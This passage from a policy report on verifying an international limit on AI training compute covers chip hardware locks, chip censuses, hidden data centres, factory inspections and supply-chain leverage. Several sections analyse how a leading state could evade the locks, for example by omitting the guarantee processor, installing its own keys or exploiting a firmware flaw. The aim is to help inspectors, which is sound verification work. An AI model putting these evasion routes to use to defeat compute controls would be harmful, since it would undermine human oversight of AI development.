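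Retrofitting the old chips would take longer than counting them. Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers. Baker and colleagues describe external devices that could be added to chips already in use to intercept the data passing between them or measure their power consumption. The strongest kind of network device would require new hardware next to the chips, and a device that only measures use would be a weaker substitute for a lock.

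Retiring the chips is simpler but expensive. At the $30,000 a chip used earlier, scrapping 1.45 million H100s would cost about $44 billion, though old chips are worth less than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten mention a cheaper alternative, in which owners switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors keep checking that those chips stay off. The leader might be more willing to accept this because it could turn the chips back on if the agreement collapsed, but the rival would therefore have to count the idle chips as a reserve.

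### Finding data centres that nobody declared

A census counts only recorded chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of any limit on computing into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden capacity. They argue that finding hidden capacity will become unmanageable first as the dangerous amount of computing falls. Monitoring a known chip works much the same way whether the limit is high or low, and only a few companies can make new chips. But hidden sites become harder to find as they get smaller, because they look more like ordinary buildings.

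Cooling equipment is the main sign of a chip cluster visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container with no distinctive cooling. Electricity records also do little to identify a cluster of 100, because a load of 100 kilowatts is normal for millions of businesses and an owner could generate its own power.

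Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. They acknowledge that this limit depends on one open analysis, a data-centre classifier by Joshua Clymer. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the test did not cover sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also detect sites that public research misses. But newer chips do more work for the same power, so a 10-megawatt site built now could hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

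A single site at this limit would need four years for the forbidden run. After about 15 months of threefold yearly improvement, it could train an equally capable model in one year. Deliberate concealment is a larger and more immediate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. One site of 100,000 chips would match the entire example fleet.

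Koopmanschap and Barten also try to estimate the largest possible hidden cluster. Epoch could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of these to China and the rest to a mixture of small firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This ceiling is less reassuring for the leader's offer than it looks, because a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place. Epoch has located sites holding only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it was looking for large sites. If the leader's own companies cooperated in the deception, some of the hidden chips could come from the 15.7 million with a named owner.

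The paper leaves out consumer cards, legal obstacles and the question of how the United States and China would check each other. It also assumes that controls on new chips work. If they do, the search for hidden capacity has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. Detecting new chips that lack locks is a separate problem for the rival, but if it missed any, the search would have to continue permanently.

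Aarne and Petrie suggest that intelligence agencies could also watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes, and for industrial sites that might be secretly turned into data centres. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips would be more reliable than looking for data centres, because a state that had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 of them. The census is therefore more important than satellite photographs.

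### Training spread over many sites

Small sites matter more if they can work together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres of 5,000 each, and suggest that a state could easily afford such a run if it cost 30% more than one at a single site. The 30% is only an illustration, but on that assumption the forbidden run would take about 188 days instead of 145. Each site would use around 5 megawatts, which falls in the range that Clymer's sample did not cover.

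Developers already train large models in more than one place. Google trained early Gemini models across several data centres joined by its own very fast network, using 49,000 to 78,000 chips by public estimates. Startups have trained much smaller models over ordinary internet connections. A secret run would fall somewhere between these cases, with frontier scale but fewer or slower links than Google's. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected methods for training across sites to become good enough for a state to use, but considered it unclear how far they would improve.

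The loss of efficiency depends largely on how often the sites exchange updates. For the trillion-parameter model used earlier, one exchange takes about 17 minutes over a link of one gigabyte a second. If the sites stopped to do this every four hours, they would lose about 7% of their time. The larger loss is likely to come from less efficient learning, because sites that work apart for longer may need more operations to reach the same result.

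Splitting the run also gives the rival a new clue to look for, the traffic between sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that intercepting communications would reveal little about a secret training cluster, since the heavy traffic stays inside the building. But 20 cooperating sites would each have to send about a thousand gigabytes at regular intervals, and encryption would hide the content but not the volume. A leader could still disguise the traffic among a large cloud company's normal data flows, so this clue would be most useful against isolated sites with no other reason to send so much data.

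### Using and refining finished models

The leader could also train a permitted model on locked chips, copy it to unlocked ones and improve it there without triggering the run limit. If the improvement took a tenth as many operations as the forbidden run, 1.45 million unlocked chips could do it in a day.

A separate limit on refinement would be very hard to enforce by searching for sites. The strictest proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and refinement above 10²³, and monitor clusters down to 16 H100s. At the speed assumed here, 100 chips in a shipping container could reach the refinement limit in 29 days.

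Running models needs even less coordination, since separate copies can work in separate places. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents for all its work at the end of 2025. The leader's unlocked tenth would be about as large, and could run a great many AI research assistants. But old chips may become less suitable for this fairly quickly. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that newer chips are especially good at running agents.

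The best defence is to stop the model from leaving the locked chips. Scher and Thiergart say that keeping its parameters in a few closely guarded data centres may be the only chance to monitor its use. They warn that protection good enough to resist the most capable states could take many years to develop, and here the leading state would be guarding the model against its own government.

### Whether governing the largest clusters is enough

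Aarne and Petrie offer an answer to much of this. Better methods let a small cluster train what only a large one could train before, but they also let the large cluster train something better. Whoever has the most computing capacity should therefore stay ahead, and can use stronger AI to defend against weaker AI. They conclude that governing the moving frontier is probably enough, without trying to hold every cluster below a fixed level of capability forever. Scher and Thiergart make a similar point, but only for improved methods that are widely available.

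The argument is convincing for a criminal group or a small state with a few thousand hidden chips. It is weaker when the state with the most computing is the one hiding chips. In 145 days, 1.45 million unlocked chips could do 7.3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 14 times the run limit on the locked chips. The most advanced model would then come from the hidden chips, and the rival would have nothing stronger to defend itself with. Chinese companies owned about 1.12 million H100-equivalents by Epoch's count, which excludes smuggled and rented chips. If 10% of the world's stock is in China, the total there is about 2 million. The leader's unlocked tenth would be between 0.7 and 1.3 times the rival's entire capacity.

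Uncounted chips would undermine the total limit much less than the run limit. Suppose the leader may use five times as much computing as the rival, or about 10 million H100-equivalents if the rival has 2 million. Secretly using another 1.45 million would raise the leader's total by about 14%, which would be a breach but would change the balance between the two states only slightly. A census that missed a tenth of the leader's chips might therefore be good enough for the total limit, but the run limit would need one that missed fewer than three in a thousand.

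A poor census weakens the run limit more if hidden sites can train a model together. Suppose 1.45 million chips were split among 145 hidden sites of 10,000. Each site working alone would need four years for the forbidden run, but all of them working together at a 30% penalty would need 13 days. The rival would have to plan for joint training unless it had good evidence that the leader's distributed training methods were no better than the published ones.

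## Watching for newly made chips without the lock

A perfect census covers only the chips that exist when inspectors finish it, and chipmakers keep making more. Even if every accelerator the leader owns has a flawless lock, the rival keeps its key safe, and inspectors have found every hidden site, the leader can still order accelerators without the lock and install them in a new building.

Aarne and Petrie concede that nothing in the lock prevents this, so states would have to keep renegotiating which chips need flexHEG protection. The leader's promise not to make unlocked chips is the kind of promise that failed in the worked example. The offer is useful to the rival only if the leader would need a long time to make enough unlocked chips, or could not make them alone.

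### How an unlocked chip would come about

After design, fabrication and packaging, manufacturers mount the chip on a circuit board and put the boards into servers, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. The leader could leave out the lock at any of these stages, and the later the stage, the less time it needs to produce unlocked chips.

A separate guarantee processor is the easiest kind of lock to omit. The accelerator is the same chip with or without it, so a factory could replace the processor with a simple part that passes data straight through. If the leader started with finished accelerators, this might take a few days or weeks.

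A subtler method is for a factory to build the complete guarantee processor but install three public keys that all belong to the leader. Under an electron microscope, the device's circuits would match the agreed design, but only the leader would control it. Inspectors would have to test the device as well as examine its circuits, for example by having it sign a message listing its keys.

Designers can block the quickest ways around the lock by making the accelerator depend on it. The accelerator's circuits could be designed to start only after a guarantee processor with the agreed keys has answered a challenge. To get around this, the leader would have to change the silicon, which requires new fabrication.

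A revised chip design needs new masks, the patterned plates that lithography machines use to print each layer. In August 2024, Nvidia said it had changed a mask because too many of its first Blackwell chips were coming out faulty, and press reports put the delay at three months or more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 200,000 of the B200, an early Blackwell model, in the last three months of that year. Removing a lock with parts all over the chip would probably take longer than Nvidia's fix.

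Design time would still give the rival little protection, because engineers can prepare the design files while the leader is keeping the agreement. The leader might not need a revised design, because it already has complete designs for the last accelerators it made before the lock and could order more of those chips if the manufacturer kept the masks.

### How long production takes

The industry estimates that processing a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips at once, takes 14 to 20 weeks for the most advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes about ten more weeks, with a range of eight to 14, between the finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four of those weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight. New chips would therefore arrive 22 to 34 weeks, or roughly five to eight months, after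 the leader started the wafers.

| Where the leader starts | Time until unlocked accelerators ship |
|---|---|
| Finished accelerators, leaving out a separate guarantee processor | Days to weeks |
| Finished wafers | About 10 weeks |
| New wafers from masks it already has | 5 to 8 months |
| New wafers for a revised design | 5 to 8 months, plus any design and mask work not done in advance |

Changing the package may add to the ten weeks. The most common packaging method is TSMC's CoWoS, and Parekh, in *AI*, cites a press report that designing its base, called an interposer, can take months.

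Stocks of finished chips can remove the delay altogether. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so at the speed assumed throughout, 700,000 of them could finish the forbidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 21 days. A similar stock not yet fitted with guarantee processors would be the most dangerous thing the leader could own under the agreement. The rules should therefore limit how many finished accelerators may be held without a lock, and chipmakers should fit the lock as early in production as they can.

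### How quickly new chips overtake old ones

Suppose every chip the leader owns has a lock on the day it changes its mind, and every chip it receives from then on has none. If its total computing capacity grows by a factor g each year, then after t years the total is gᵗ times the old stock. The unlocked part is the difference, gᵗ − 1 times the old stock. It equals the locked part when gᵗ = 2, which gives

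t = ln 2 / ln g.

This is the time the stock takes to double.

| Growth of the stock in a year | Where the figure comes from | Time until unlocked chips match locked ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | A marked slowdown | 12 months |
| 2.3-fold | A slight slowdown | 10 months |
| 2.6-fold | Epoch AI's latest yearly figure, November 2026 | 9 months |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 | 8 months |
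| 3.3-fold | Epoch AI's earlier average since 2022 | 7 months |

Growth in quarterly sales could speed up or slow down. According to Epoch AI, it has fallen from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

These times start when the first unlocked chips arrive. If the leader has to begin with new wafers, locked chips already in production keep arriving for another five to eight months. At the latest growth rate, unlocked chips would then match locked ones 14 to 17 months after the leader's decision. The calculation also assumes that the leader's stock grows as fast as the world's and that no old chips fail.

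Part of the growth comes from better chips, so the unlocked half would also be the newer half. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that a leading design typically stops being used for the most advanced training runs 3.9 years after release, so the locked chips would gradually become the ones the leader cared about least.

A leader that cheated on only part of its production would never reach the crossover. If a tenth of new chips lacked the lock, they would make up about 6% of the leader's computing capacity after a year of 2.6-fold growth, and could never exceed 10%. These chips would hardly affect the limit on total computing, but they would be more than enough to break the limit on a single run.

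### A cluster in two days

The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, so makers added roughly 13 million that year. If yearly additions grow 2.5-fold, makers would add about 33 million in 2026, or some 90,000 a day. The United States would receive about 65,000 of those a day if it keeps the 72% share it has had since 2022.

| Output the leader diverts | H100-equivalents | Time to finish the forbidden run |
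|---|---|---|
| A day and a half | 100,000 | 145 days |
| A week | 455,000 | 32 days |
| 30 days | 1.95 million | 7 days |

The daily figure depends on an extrapolation, but one company's sales support its order of magnitude. At the rate Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives for Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026, Google's chips alone could fill a 100,000-chip cluster in less than five days.

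Almost all of the delay therefore comes from production. Once unlocked chips begin to leave the factory, the leader needs only a day or two of output to build a cluster that can finish the forbidden run within five months. If it waited a month for more chips, the run would take only a week, so it would finish sooner than if it had started with 100,000.

A cluster of that size would not stand out either. Epoch AI reports that the world's largest AI data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and that the record has since doubled every seven months. If that pace has held, the largest now has about 1.3 million. The leader could put unlocked chips into a building that inspectors already knew about and claim that the building was waiting for locked ones.

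Small diversions are hard to catch by counting. About 40,000 unlocked chips could finish the forbidden run in a year, and the leader would receive that many in about 15 hours. They amount to one in 600 of the 24 million chips it would receive in a year. To catch the diversion, the inspectors' records of new production would have to be accurate to better than 0.2%.

### Watching the factories

The rival gets more notice if its inspectors find unlocked chips earlier in production. Chips found when a plant starts the wafers are still five to eight months from shipping. Finding them as finished wafers gives about ten weeks' notice, and chips found during board assembly may be only days from use.

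*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have a technical body follow each AI chip from fabrication through sale, transfer and installation. Any plant that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds inspections to confirm that plants make only authorised designs and that new chips carry the required hardware controls. If a plant had to close, satellites and electricity records could show that it stayed closed.

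Great powers have accepted inspectors at their factories before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Their job was simpler than inspecting a chip plant would be, because a missile is large and a treaty could ban it outright. A chip plant would keep making almost the same product, and inspectors would have to notice that the lock was missing.

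Inspectors may do best to check masks, since no plant can print a chip without them. They could seal the masks of older, unlocked designs and compare each new set with the agreed circuit before the plant used it. This would be easier than taking apart finished chips, although the leader would have to let foreigners see at least part of its most valuable designs. Checking masks would not detect a factory that installed the wrong keys later, so inspectors would also have to test finished devices.

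Aarne and Petrie propose registering both the plants and the machines inside them. Inspectors would visit plants at random to confirm that the production lines were not making unregistered AI chips and that each registered machine was still in its place on its registered line. This would make it harder to build a second production line in secret, but a registered machine could still switch from printing locked chips to printing unlocked ones on the same day.

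#### Logic wafers are a poor place to count

Processors for phones, personal computers and network equipment are made on the same advanced production lines as AI chips. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a secret order would be easy to hide among the rest.

If each wafer yields 30 usable chips the size of an H100, a 100,000-chip cluster takes about 3,300 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that plants worldwide produced nearly 1.1 million wafers of the relevant types in the last quarter of 2025, so the cluster would use 0.3% of one quarter's output. Its estimates of TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2025 differ from those of another research firm, SemiAnalysis, by 4% to 13%. Outsiders could not detect a 0.3% discrepancy, and only inspectors with access to the plants' own records might.

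#### Packaging and memory

The same four designers used more than 90% of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI notes that makers produce both almost entirely for AI. An inspector who sees a stack of this memory or a CoWoS line in use can therefore assume it is for AI chips.

Inspectors can also check the makers' figures against memory deliveries. An H100 has five working memory stacks, so a million stacks are enough for 200,000 chips. If memory makers delivered a million stacks for H100s and the packaging plants reported 190,000 finished chips, the leader would have to explain where the other 50,000 stacks went. Some would be in faulty packages and others in storage, so inspectors would need to count scrap and stocks as well.

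Stocks are a serious gap in this check. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that the share meant for AI chips, roughly three quarters, was mostly memory. If each chip needed $5,000 of memory, that would be enough for more than 500,000 chips. A leader planning a breach could build up such a stock under an ordinary commercial justification, then stop reporting what it used.

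Some chips avoid both checks. According to Parekh's newsletter, some start-ups deliberately avoid CoWoS, and Cerebras, an American company, makes a wafer-sized processor that uses neither CoWoS nor high-bandwidth memory. Such products are a small part of the market, but a leading state that knew inspectors were watching the memory makers would have a reason to buy more of them. The list of monitored chips therefore has to be based on performance as well as on whether a chip uses these parts.

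#### Lithography machines and secret plants

The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Each weighs about 165 tons, so a government could hardly collect a set of them unnoticed. Inspectors can count the machines to estimate the most the leader could produce, but the count doesn't show which chips a declared plant is making.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret plant for advanced AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. They expect this to remain true for some years, but to change as dangerous AI systems need less computing and simpler chips suffice. They also think tracking new chips from the factory, restricting transfers and halting untracked production would together be enough to control new chips at present. Of the eight proposed agreements they compare, six include production tracking, but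 only three include factory inspections and two production caps.

Their assessment covers only technical feasibility and leaves out sovereignty, which is the main difficulty here. Inspectors can report that the leader has begun making unlocked chips, but they cannot shut down a plant on its territory, and the leader can expel them. A known plant whose government has decided to ignore or deceive the inspectors is therefore more worrying than a secret one.

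A false production run would involve designers, mask makers, plant engineers and packaging staff, often in several countries. With so many people involved, the whistleblower programmes and staff interviews that Baker and colleagues recommend would have a better chance of exposing the deception. The leader would also find it harder to silence those employed abroad.

### Limiting production itself

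The draft treaty's executive council could also cap yearly AI chip production to keep any country from building up spare capacity for a rapid breakout. If the leader's yearly output could not exceed a quarter of its locked stock, it would need four years instead of nine months to match that stock with unlocked chips.

A state whose chip stock grows 2.6-fold a year adds 1.6 times its existing stock every year, so capping additions at a quarter of that stock would cut its purchases by more than 80%. The cap would work only if the industry did not keep idle plants ready to restart. A milder cap would lose most of its effect on the run limit, because at almost any commercially useful level of production, a few days of output are enough for a dangerous cluster.

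### How independent the leader really is

The United States cannot yet produce its AI chips without foreign help. TSMC is investing heavily in Arizona and building plants in Japan and Germany, but it still makes most of its chips in Taiwan. The other steps in the supply chain depend on different countries.

| Link in the chain | Main suppliers | What the United States has at home |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC, mainly in Taiwan | TSMC's Arizona plants and Intel's own factories |
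| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron | Micron is American, but has made this memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC in Taiwan | Intel's plant in New Mexico; Amkor planned to open one in Arizona in 2028 |
| EUV machines | ASML in the Netherlands | Machines already installed, and an ASML subsidiary in California that makes their light sources |
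| Coating tools, chemicals and blank wafers | Mostly Japanese firms | Partial substitutes and whatever stocks its plants hold |

Domestic production of logic wafers is no longer negligible. TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. TSMC originally planned for the plant to make 20,000 wafers a month. If all of them were used for H100-type chips, at 30 usable chips a wafer, the plant would make 600,000 chips a month, enough for the 100,000-chip cluster in five days.

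Those chips would still need memory and packaging. As of late 2025, Blackwell wafers from Arizona had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Intel could package some chips at home with its own methods, but it would have to adapt designs made for TSMC's process. The leader would also need a large enough stockpile of memory.

Even if the leader solved both problems, it would take much longer without foreign help to make more new chips than it has locked ones. If American capacity grew 2.6-fold from 14.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would reach about 38 million by the end of 2026. The Arizona plant, making 7.2 million a year, would take more than five years to match that, compared with about nine months for the full international supply chain.

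Dependence on foreign suppliers protects the total limit far better than the run limit. Without TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, the leader could not replace its locked fleet quickly. But it could probably collect enough chips for one forbidden run from domestic wafers, stockpiled memory and finished stock. The protection will weaken with each American plant that opens.

### Whether suppliers could be the real keyholders

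A signature on a licence controls only chips that check for it, but a supplier can refuse to make chips that lack the lock. TSMC, the Korean memory makers and ASML could act as keyholders for the production line. The leader would need all of them, so any one supplier could block production, as in a k-of-n signing scheme where every keyholder must sign.

Such a refusal would act at different speeds along the supply chain. If TSMC stopped packaging chips, the flow of finished chips would drop at once to what American plants could package. A memory embargo would cut production once the leader's stocks ran out. A refusal by ASML to service its machines would take longer to have an effect, unless ASML also disabled them remotely. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could do this to the EUV machines it had sold to TSMC, as a precaution against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Such a switch on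 machines in Arizona would be a powerful foreign key, and the United States would presumably object to it for the same reasons Nvidia gave against kill switches on chips.

The harder problem is whether the suppliers would ever use their power against the state they rely on for their defence. Suppose the governments of South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan would each independently give way to American pressure 80% of the time. All four would then give way 41% of the time, and at least one would refuse the other 59%. But the same threat to withdraw military protection would work on several of them at once, so the real chance of a refusal is lower.

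The leader also has leverage over its suppliers, because chip plants everywhere use American design software and equipment. Washington has already used this leverage against Huawei. Epoch AI notes that American export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and that Huawei's AI chips now come from a separate manufacturing chain. TSMC can therefore refuse a large customer, but it refused Huawei because the United States required it to.

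Laws passed in advance might make a refusal more likely. The Netherlands could license the servicing of advanced machines only while inspectors certified that the plant using them was making locked chips, and South Korea could attach the same condition to exports of memory. A minister under American pressure would then have to change a law in public instead of quietly approving a shipment. The leading state would have to invite these laws and, to be convincing, accept that it would suffer from them.

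China, as the rival, would not value all these suppliers equally. It claims Taiwan as its territory, so it would be unlikely to sign an agreement that treated Taipei as an independent keyholder. It would have more reason to trust a South Korean or Dutch condition, because both countries sell chips or equipment to China and would lose business if relations collapsed. But a supplier that earned much more from the leader would probably still favour the leader.

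The rival is also a supplier. China produces most of the world's refined rare earths and gallium, which manufacturers use in chips and chipmaking equipment, and in 2025 it tightened its export controls on rare earths. It could use such controls to punish a breach to some extent without asking any neutral country. Stockpiles and other sources would limit the effect, though, and China would probably also use the controls in trade disputes unrelated to AI.

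### Keeping the supply chain divided on purpose

If suppliers protect the rival only while the leader needs them, the leader could agree to leave at least one essential step in chipmaking abroad and not build a replacement at home. This would back its promise not to make unlocked chips with a physical obstacle, since it would first have to build the missing plants.

The European Coal and Steel Community is a partial precedent. Harack and colleagues cite it as a case where states pooled resources that touched their core interests in security and prosperity. When France proposed it in 1950, the stated aim was to make war with Germany "materially impossible" by putting both countries' coal and steel under a common authority. But France and Germany both belonged to the community and could see how it worked. A divided chip industry would mainly tie the leader to its own allies, and the rival would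 have to trust those ties from outside.

The leader would have to choose carefully which production step to leave out. Leaving out logic wafers would give the rival the most time, because TSMC's first Arizona plant took about four and a half years to go from its announcement in May 2020 to volume production. It would also leave phones, cars and weapons dependent on foreign plants. Leaving out packaging or high-bandwidth memory would do much less damage to other industries, since nearly all the output of those two steps goes into AI chips.

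Packaging is probably easier to rebuild. Epoch AI's figures suggest that TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from around 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000. The leader would be slower without TSMC's experience, but it could hire engineers and start with Intel's methods. Memory looks like the better candidate, though the leader's own Micron already knows how to make it. For that to work, Micron would have to keep its production abroad, under a government willing to stop it from moving the equipment home.

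Any such promise would go against current American policy. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing in the United States, largely because depending on Taiwan is dangerous. A Chinese blockade of the island could cut off the supply of new chips in a few weeks, whether or not the United States had broken any agreement. Keeping the missing step in South Korea or the Netherlands would reduce that risk but not remove it, because South Korean plants lie within range of North Korean and Chinese missiles.

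A divided supply chain would need limits on stocks too, because a state with enough stored memory chips could build a forbidden cluster without a memory factory. Inspectors could limit the leader to a few weeks' supply, but American chipmakers would then have little protection against an ordinary shortage, and memory was perhaps the scarcest part of an AI chip in late 2025. A leader might accept this limit for memory alone, but it would be much less likely to accept one for every part that a new, unlocked accelerator needs.

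## Using the lock as a warning and planning the response

A leader determined to break its promise could tamper with its chips, use old ones that have no lock, or make new ones without it. The lock could still be useful if a breach could not be hidden and took long enough for the rival to react. Aarne and Petrie rely on this weaker claim when they argue that a chipmaking state could leave an agreement only gradually. On this view, the lock serves mainly as a warning, and its value depends on how early the warning comes and what the rival can do afterwards.

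### What the rival would see

The leader can breach the agreement overtly, by announcing that it is leaving or making no effort to hide the breach, or covertly, while still claiming to comply. The same inspection system can be very good at revealing one kind of breach and poor at revealing the other.

| What the leader does | What the rival would notice |
|---|---|
| Expels inspectors or closes a site to them | The refusal itself, the same day |
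| Cuts seals or switches off cameras | Lost pictures at once, broken seals at the next visit |
| Opens tens of thousands of enclosures | Chips that stop answering challenges |
| Keeps its data centres running after their licences lapse | Buildings that still draw power and give off heat |
| Starts unlocked wafers at a monitored plant | Masks that don't match the agreed design |
| Uses a hidden flaw to get round the lock | Possibly nothing, if it can also forge the chips' reports |
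| Persuades the neutral to sign a secret extension | Nothing, unless the neutral's signing device keeps a reliable record |
| Trains on old chips at several small sites | Perhaps the traffic between the sites |
| Copies a finished model or refines it on unlocked chips | Probably nothing |
| Prepares new chip designs and stocks up on memory | Activity that looks like ordinary business |

The first five acts involve large numbers of chips or people, or a direct confrontation with inspectors. The others are hard to detect because they need few chips, take place outside the lock, or exploit a fault in it. They become more dangerous each year as training methods improve.

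How much warning the rival gets also depends on how the leader defeats the lock. Aarne and Petrie expect a breach to be slow if someone has to tamper with each chip by hand. If a team needed a day for each enclosure, 400 teams would need 100 days to unlock 40,000 chips, and the rival could notice within the first few days. A firmware flaw could unlock the whole fleet in an afternoon. Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out such a flaw, which would remove most of the warning the enclosures were meant to provide.

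### How much warning is enough

Warning time is the interval between the rival's detecting a breach and the leader's gaining a decisive advantage from it. The lock reassures the rival only if this interval is longer than the time the rival needs to respond, which includes confirming the breach, choosing a response, carrying it out and waiting for it to take effect. If T is the time from the start of the breach to the decisive advantage, D is the delay before detection and R is the response time, the condition is

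T − D > R.

Suppose the leader secretly starts the forbidden run on 100,000 unlocked chips. Training takes 145 days, and turning the finished model into a decisive advantage takes another 60, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the rival finds the cluster on day 90, it has 115 days of warning. A response that takes 100 days would arrive in time.

A year later, with methods three times as efficient, training an equally capable model takes 48 days and the whole breach takes 108. Detection on day 90 now leaves 18 days, far too few for the same response. The rival would have to find the cluster within about a week after it starts work. An inspection schedule that was adequate when the agreement began can become useless within a year, even if the leader's chips and the inspectors' methods stay the same.

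Nuclear inspectors face a more predictable version of this problem. They aim to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, and of plutonium in used fuel within about three months, because used fuel takes longer to turn into a weapon. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that inspectors can estimate a state's breakout time from its uranium stocks and enrichment plants. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and the link between computing and performance is poorly understood. The 60 days in the example could therefore be 10 or 1,000.

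*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) formalizes the condition in a model of two countries that pause AI development while their computing capacity keeps growing. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it learns less from the leader's work as the gap closes. After a year of pause it would need only 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74, because it has more computing capacity. Detecting a breach ten months after it began would therefore be soon enough if the breach began at the start of the agreement, but too late if it began a year in.

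In the leader's offer, the danger comes from the other direction. Gan does not derive how long a leader's secret advance takes to become decisive, but assumes 12 months in the main example. Gan notes that this window runs out first if it also shrinks as computing power grows. The paper assumes that research capacity doubles every year, so progress that would have taken the leader 12 months at the start would take about seven months after one year and a little under four after two.

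Detection also costs money, and each country will pay for it only up to what it gains from the agreement. With Gan's illustrative values, a country gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from a successful breach and 1.0 from being caught and returning to the race. A 32% chance of detection in time is then enough to make cheating unattractive, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of detection. After 18.9 months in this example, the required effort costs more than the countries will pay. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If the leader's window shrank as well, the agreement would last a little over a year.

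Gan admits that no evidence supports the payoffs behind these dates, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. They do show that monitoring strong enough to deter a leader can fall well short of reassuring its rival. At the 32% level, a leader that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Even at the highest level of monitoring both sides would pay for, inspectors would catch cheating in time in only about half of cases. A rival that trusted the leader to weigh the payoffs might accept these odds, but one that feared an ambitious or reckless leader would want much better ones.

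### What broken seals achieved in North Korea and Iran

Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have long used seals and cameras as an alarm. A government could easily cut the metal seal on a store of nuclear material, but the broken seal would show inspectors that someone had opened the store. In two cases governments removed such seals openly, with very different consequences.

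North Korea had agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze its plutonium facilities at Nyongbyon, and inspectors had stayed there since. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how North Korea ended the freeze in December 2002. On 12 December it told the agency of its decision and asked it to remove its seals and cameras. On 21 December it cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day it cut those on the pond holding more than 8,000 used fuel rods, and over the following two days it cut seals at the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant, where plutonium could be extracted. It told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to go on 31 December.

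The system worked almost perfectly as an alarm. The agency had nine days' notice and learned of the first cut seals the same day. But the warning did not stop North Korea. On 6 January the agency's board condemned North Korea and demanded that it let the inspectors back, and its director warned of a report to the Security Council, according to PBS (2003). Four days later North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions over the nuclear programme only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, almost four years after cutting the seals.

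North Korea's neighbours and the United States had far more time between warning and weapon than a rival could expect with AI, and their response still failed. They had good reasons to hold back, including the North Korean artillery within range of Seoul. A leading AI state would be harder to coerce than North Korea. If a rival's response is too dangerous to carry out, more warning time will not make it safer.

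The seals also covered only the places where they were fixed. In October 2002 the United States reported that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which no seal at Nyongbyon could have revealed. Old chips not covered by the lock would create the same gap. Once the seals had gone, the IAEA could no longer verify that nobody had diverted nuclear material. A broken seal gives one clear warning, after which the inspectors know less than before.

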